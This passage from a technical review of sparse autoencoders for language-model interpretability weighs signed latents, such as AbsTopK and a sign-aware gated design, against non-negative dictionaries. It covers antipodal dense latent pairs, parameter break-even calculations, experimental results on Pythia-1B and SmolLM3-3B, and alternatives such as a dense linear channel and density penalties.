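Signed latents also do not guarantee better reconstruction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared AbsTopK with a non-negative Gated autoencoder of the same width on the output of a middle layer's MLP block in Pythia-1B. With an average of 64 active latents each, AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance and the Gated autoencoder explained 71%.

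### Do dense pairs disappear?

Dorrell reports that dense antipodal pairs disappear in autoencoders that use AbsTopK, and credits the finding to Sun and colleagues. But Sun and colleagues say their results on pairs cover TopK and JumpReLU, and Dorrell adds no experiment on AbsTopK. The claim still needs a direct test, although there is good reason to expect it to hold.

Suppose an AbsTopK dictionary contains two latents with opposite encoder directions and with decoder directions d and −d, and their pre-activations on some input are 3 and −3. Their absolute values are equal, so AbsTopK will usually keep both. The first contributes 3d, and the second contributes (−3)(−d) = 3d. The pair uses two of the k places to do what one latent could do with a larger value, so the training objective favors using one of the latents for something else.

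One could test the claim by training AbsTopK and TopK autoencoders on the same layer and comparing the antipodality scores of their dense latents. The comparison should also count pairs of near-identical latents, because a signed latent and its mirror image are duplicates.

Even if the pairs disappear, the dense signals behind them will remain, since the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that these signals are in the activation vectors. Using signed latents would probably result in about half as many dense latents, each active on more tokens.

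### A gated autoencoder with a two-sided dead zone

AbsTopK activates the same number of latents on every token. Zhu and colleagues suggested that JumpReLU could also have a threshold on each side of zero, which would let the number vary, but left this to future work. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* develops the idea for Gated autoencoders.

Let t be the component of the activation vector along a latent's decoder direction, measured from the offset. The latent's gate computes αt + β, where α and β are learned and α is positive. The latent is positive if the result exceeds a threshold δ₊, negative if it falls below −δ₋, and zero in the dead zone between them. Outside the dead zone, the latent's value is a linear function of t.

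The thresholds determine only whether the latent is active, so they don't shrink its value. If both thresholds are 1 and the latent otherwise passes t through unchanged, inputs of 3, 0.4 and −2 give outputs of 3, 0 and −2. Soft thresholding, the signed counterpart of ReLU with an L1 penalty, gives 2, 0 and −1 for the same inputs.

On the artificial data with 128 signed variables, signed autoencoders with 128 latents and soft thresholding had average scaling errors of 0.24 for positive values and 0.26 for negative ones. With the gated design, these errors fell to 0.04 and 0.06. The gated design's reconstruction error was also within 0.1% of that of a non-negative Gated autoencoder with 256 latents.

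The loss needs an extra term to train the gate. This term trains the gate's own output to reconstruct the activation vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, only about two latents were active per token on Pythia-1B's MLP output, and 98% of the latents were dead, meaning never active.

The two thresholds are unnecessary because adjusting β has the same effect. For example, a gate with α = 1, β = 0 and thresholds of 3 and 1 makes the latent positive when t is above 3 and negative when t is below −1. Setting β to −1 and both thresholds to 2 gives the same result. Separate scales for positive and negative values made almost no difference, so the paper recommends one threshold and one scale per latent.

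### When does a signed latent save parameters?

In the original design, a signed latent has three more parameters than an ordinary Gated latent. It saves parameters overall only if enough features come in opposed pairs. Let n be the length of the activation vector, H the number of non-negative latents and p the share of the features behind them that are paired. The encoder reuses the decoder directions, so the non-negative autoencoder has about Hn parameters. The signed one needs H(1 − p/2) latents with n + 3 parameters each. It is smaller if

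p > 6 / (n + 3)

Pythia-1B's activation vectors have length n = 2,048, so the break-even share is about 0.29%, or 48 pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. With one threshold and one scale, each latent has only one extra parameter, and the break-even share falls to about 0.10%.

In the GPT-4 autoencoder, about 0.11% of latents had a partner with a cosine below −0.9. That would fall short of the 0.29% threshold, but the threshold is lower for longer activation vectors, and 0.11% is enough once n exceeds about 5,400.

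The saving can be small even past the break-even point. If 1% of features were paired in a model with n = 2,048, the signed autoencoder would need 0.5% fewer latents and 0.35% fewer parameters. The width could be halved without loss only if every feature were paired, as in the artificial data.

### Half as many latents on real models

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* nevertheless tested dictionaries of half the width on real activation vectors, comparing signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents against non-negative Gated autoencoders with 32,768. The vectors came from three sites in a middle layer of each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The sites were the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block and the residual stream, which is the running total to which both blocks add.

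At three sites, the signed autoencoder's R² was at least as high as the other autoencoder's at every sparsity level that both covered. At the other three, it was lower at some levels, by at most 0.025. The table compares the two with an average of 64 active latents. Counts of live latents (those that aren't dead) are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Site | R², signed minus Gated | Live signed latents | Live Gated latents |
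|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | 16,000 | 9,000 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

These results probably aren't evidence that one signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, because at most sites the signed autoencoder had more live latents despite having half the width. On SmolLM3-3B's MLP output, 82% of the Gated autoencoder's latents were dead, compared with 0.1% of the signed autoencoder's.

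Doubling the Gated autoencoder's width from 16,384 to 32,768 latents also did little at this sparsity. It never raised R² by more than about 0.001, and it lowered R² by about 0.009 on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output. Matching the wider version is therefore not much harder than matching the narrower one.

A full-width Gated autoencoder could in principle reproduce any half-width signed one by using a separate latent for each side of the offset. So where the signed autoencoder reconstructs better, it must be because it trains better, not because it can represent more. A signed latent may be less likely to die because data on either side can keep it in use. The researchers also tuned the signed autoencoder's initial thresholds separately for each site, which may have helped.

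Having fewer dead latents is useful in practice because dead latents waste memory and computation, but it isn't evidence about how many signed variables the network holds.

The signed design also collapsed in 17 of 24 training runs at full width on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, while none of the 24 non-negative Gated runs did. In the worst case, R² fell to −4.3, far worse than always predicting the average activation vector.

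The thresholds were fixed at first, and the collapse typically began within about ten steps of when they became trainable. Some half-width pilot runs failed too, so width wasn't the only cause. Training periodically gives dead latents new directions, and the runs that also reset those latents' thresholds didn't collapse at either width. The paper recommends this reset together with small initial thresholds.

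### Why two-sided use doesn't count signed variables

The formula for the width would give the saving directly if we knew how many features in a real network come in opposed pairs. Since we don't, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* instead measures the share of signed latents that use both signs. A latent counts if each sign is active on at least 32 tokens of held-out text and its activations vary enough to measure their scale. The share ranged from 4% on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream at full width to 77% on the same model's MLP output at half width.

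At the same six sites, AbsTopK used 60% to 100% of its latents on both the positive and negative sides. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, it used 100% of them this way, compared with 4% or 8% for the signed gated design, depending on width. The activation vectors were the same, so most of the difference comes from the autoencoders. These results therefore don't show that up to 77% of the network's features are signed.

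AbsTopK's high share isn't surprising. Suppose a latent detects a one-sided feature, such as mentions of a particular city. When the city is absent, other features still push the latent's pre-activation slightly up or down, and on some tokens the negative value is among the k largest in absolute value. AbsTopK keeps that value, so the latent has a negative side. The gated design can set such values to zero by widening the dead zone.

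The requirement of 32 tokens is also lenient. The held-out test data contained about 1.6 million tokens per model. With 64 of 32,768 latents active at a time, the average latent would be active on about 3,100 tokens, and it could still pass if it were positive on about 99% of those tokens. Measures that require a better balance between the two sides give lower shares. For the half-width autoencoder on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output, the share drops from 77% to 39% or 28%, depending on the cutoff.

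The blinded audit described earlier is the most direct evidence. It sampled only latents that took both positive and negative values, and the judges could name an opposition between the two sides in 1.5% of them.

The share can also be too low, because an autoencoder may represent a signed variable with two latents even when it could use one, and then neither may count as two-sided. This happened in a toy experiment with 16 pairs of opposite features in a plane. When only one pair was active at a time, the autoencoder could often represent a pair with a single latent. When two or more were active at once, it did so for fewer than 5% of the pairs. The result shows that allowing negative values doesn't ensure that training merges the two halves, although 16 axes in two dimensions are far more crowded than anything expected in a language model.

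The paper compares its shares with the break-even point of 0.29% and concludes that signed latents save parameters at every site. This doesn't follow, because the break-even formula holds only if one signed latent can replace two ordinary latents without losing accuracy. That requires the two features to have exactly opposite directions, and a latent can be active on both sides of zero without meeting this condition.

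### Arbitrary signs and unrelated sides

With signed latents, the sign-flip ambiguity returns, because reversing both a latent's direction and its values leaves every reconstruction unchanged. This causes only small practical problems. Someone comparing two training runs has to use the absolute value of the cosine, and an instruction to "increase latent 812" no longer has a fixed meaning across runs. A convention, such as making the more active side positive, can fix this.

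A larger problem is that one latent can carry two unrelated features. The training objective favours pairing features that rarely occur together and have roughly opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that nothing in the objective favours pairs that make sense to people. For instance, one latent in SmolLM3-3B is positive at the ends of clauses in expository prose and negative in the middle of dialogue.

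Suppose the network stores legal citations and recipes in perpendicular directions, and one signed latent covers both. Its decoder direction is halfway between the citation direction and the opposite of the recipe direction. A citation of strength 1 with no recipe gives the latent a value of 0.71, and the reconstruction contains a citation of strength 0.5 and a recipe of strength -0.5. If a text contains both at strength 1, the latent is zero, as if neither were present. Steering the model away from citations with this latent would also push it towards recipes.

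Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A signed latent has a milder version of the same problem when its positive and negative sides represent unrelated things. It is also harder to interpret, because a researcher has to describe both sides and then decide whether they are related.

### The case for non-negative latents

Two non-negative latents can represent any signed latent, one holding the positive part of its value and the other the negative part. A signed dictionary with M latents is therefore equivalent to a non-negative one with 2M latents in which every latent has an exact opposite. Non-negative autoencoders can form such pairs but don't have to.

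Non-negative latents can represent a signed variable as an antipodal pair, but such pairs are rare. In the GPT-4 dictionary, only about 0.5% of latents had a partner with a cosine below −0.7, which suggests that most features are one-sided. If so, a signed dictionary has to leave the negative side of most latents unused or use it for something unrelated. The non-negative constraint suits features that are either absent or present to some degree, and it gives each latent a single thing to detect.

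Non-negative latents also let a researcher test whether two latents with nearly opposite decoder directions represent one variable before merging them by subtracting one value from the other. A signed latent uses a single decoder direction for both sides, so the researcher can't tell from that direction whether two separate latents would have been exactly opposite or only somewhat opposed.

This argument is weakest for dense latents, most of which have nearly opposite partners. Signed latents would probably represent these more compactly. An autoencoder could also use a few dozen signed latents for dense variables and non-negative latents for everything else.

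### A dense channel beside the sparse dictionary

Deng and colleagues (ICML 2026) go further and give up sparsity for the dense part altogether. They added a linear channel beside a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The channel compresses each activation vector into 24 numbers and expands them back into a vector. Adding it reduced the number of dense latents in the sparse autoencoder by up to 84%.

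At matched sparsity, the channel also improved the results of both BatchTopK and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders in sparse probing and in a test of whether ablating latents affects individual concepts selectively. These gains are less impressive if one counts the channel's 24 numbers, which are probably nonzero on almost every token and so add about 24 numbers to each description, even if they don't count towards L0.

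Ordinary sparse dictionaries seem to represent the same dense component inefficiently. When Deng and colleagues ablated the 787 sparse latents best aligned with it, the model's next-token loss rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 7.5 when they removed the component itself. Ablating 2,048 topic-related latents barely changed topic classification accuracy, whereas removing the component reduced it to chance. The information in the component's 24 dimensions is evidently spread over very many latents, so a pair of dense latents may capture only part of a dense variable.

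The drawback is that the channel has no preferred axes. One can mix its 24 numbers in any reversible way and get the same output by adjusting the expansion to compensate. This ambiguity is much larger than a sign flip. If the channel contains variables for position and for the model's uncertainty, we can't tell from the channel alone which combination of numbers represents each variable.

For dense variables, though, less may be lost than it seems. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that retraining an autoencoder reproduces the subspace of its dense latents but not the individual latents. If the axes within that subspace were already unreliable, a channel that identifies only the subspace more accurately reflects what training can establish. Researchers would then have to find the axes another way, such as with labelled data or interventions.

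The channel doesn't help with rare signed variables. A variable that differs from neutral on 0.1% of tokens contributes too little variance to be assigned one of the channel's 24 dimensions, so it would still need a pair of non-negative latents or one signed latent.

### Penalising density

A third option is to add a penalty to the loss that discourages dense latents, meaning those active on many tokens. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties, including one for JumpReLU autoencoders that their co-author Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped propose in 2025. They argue that dense latents reflect signals that are themselves dense in the language model, so an autoencoder should have a way to represent them.

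The position variable is away from its midpoint on about 75% of tokens. If no latent could be active on more than 10% of tokens, the autoencoder would need at least eight latents to cover it, each for a particular range of positions or kind of text. With fewer, it would leave part of the variable in the reconstruction error. Either way, the dictionary would no longer contain the antipodal pair, even though the network would still represent the variable.

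Penalizing density is easier to justify for dense latents that don't represent a dense variable. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy sums of many sparse features, and a penalty might push the autoencoder to separate those features. But the penalty depends only on how often a latent is active, so it would suppress the pair that tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token along with any noisy sums.
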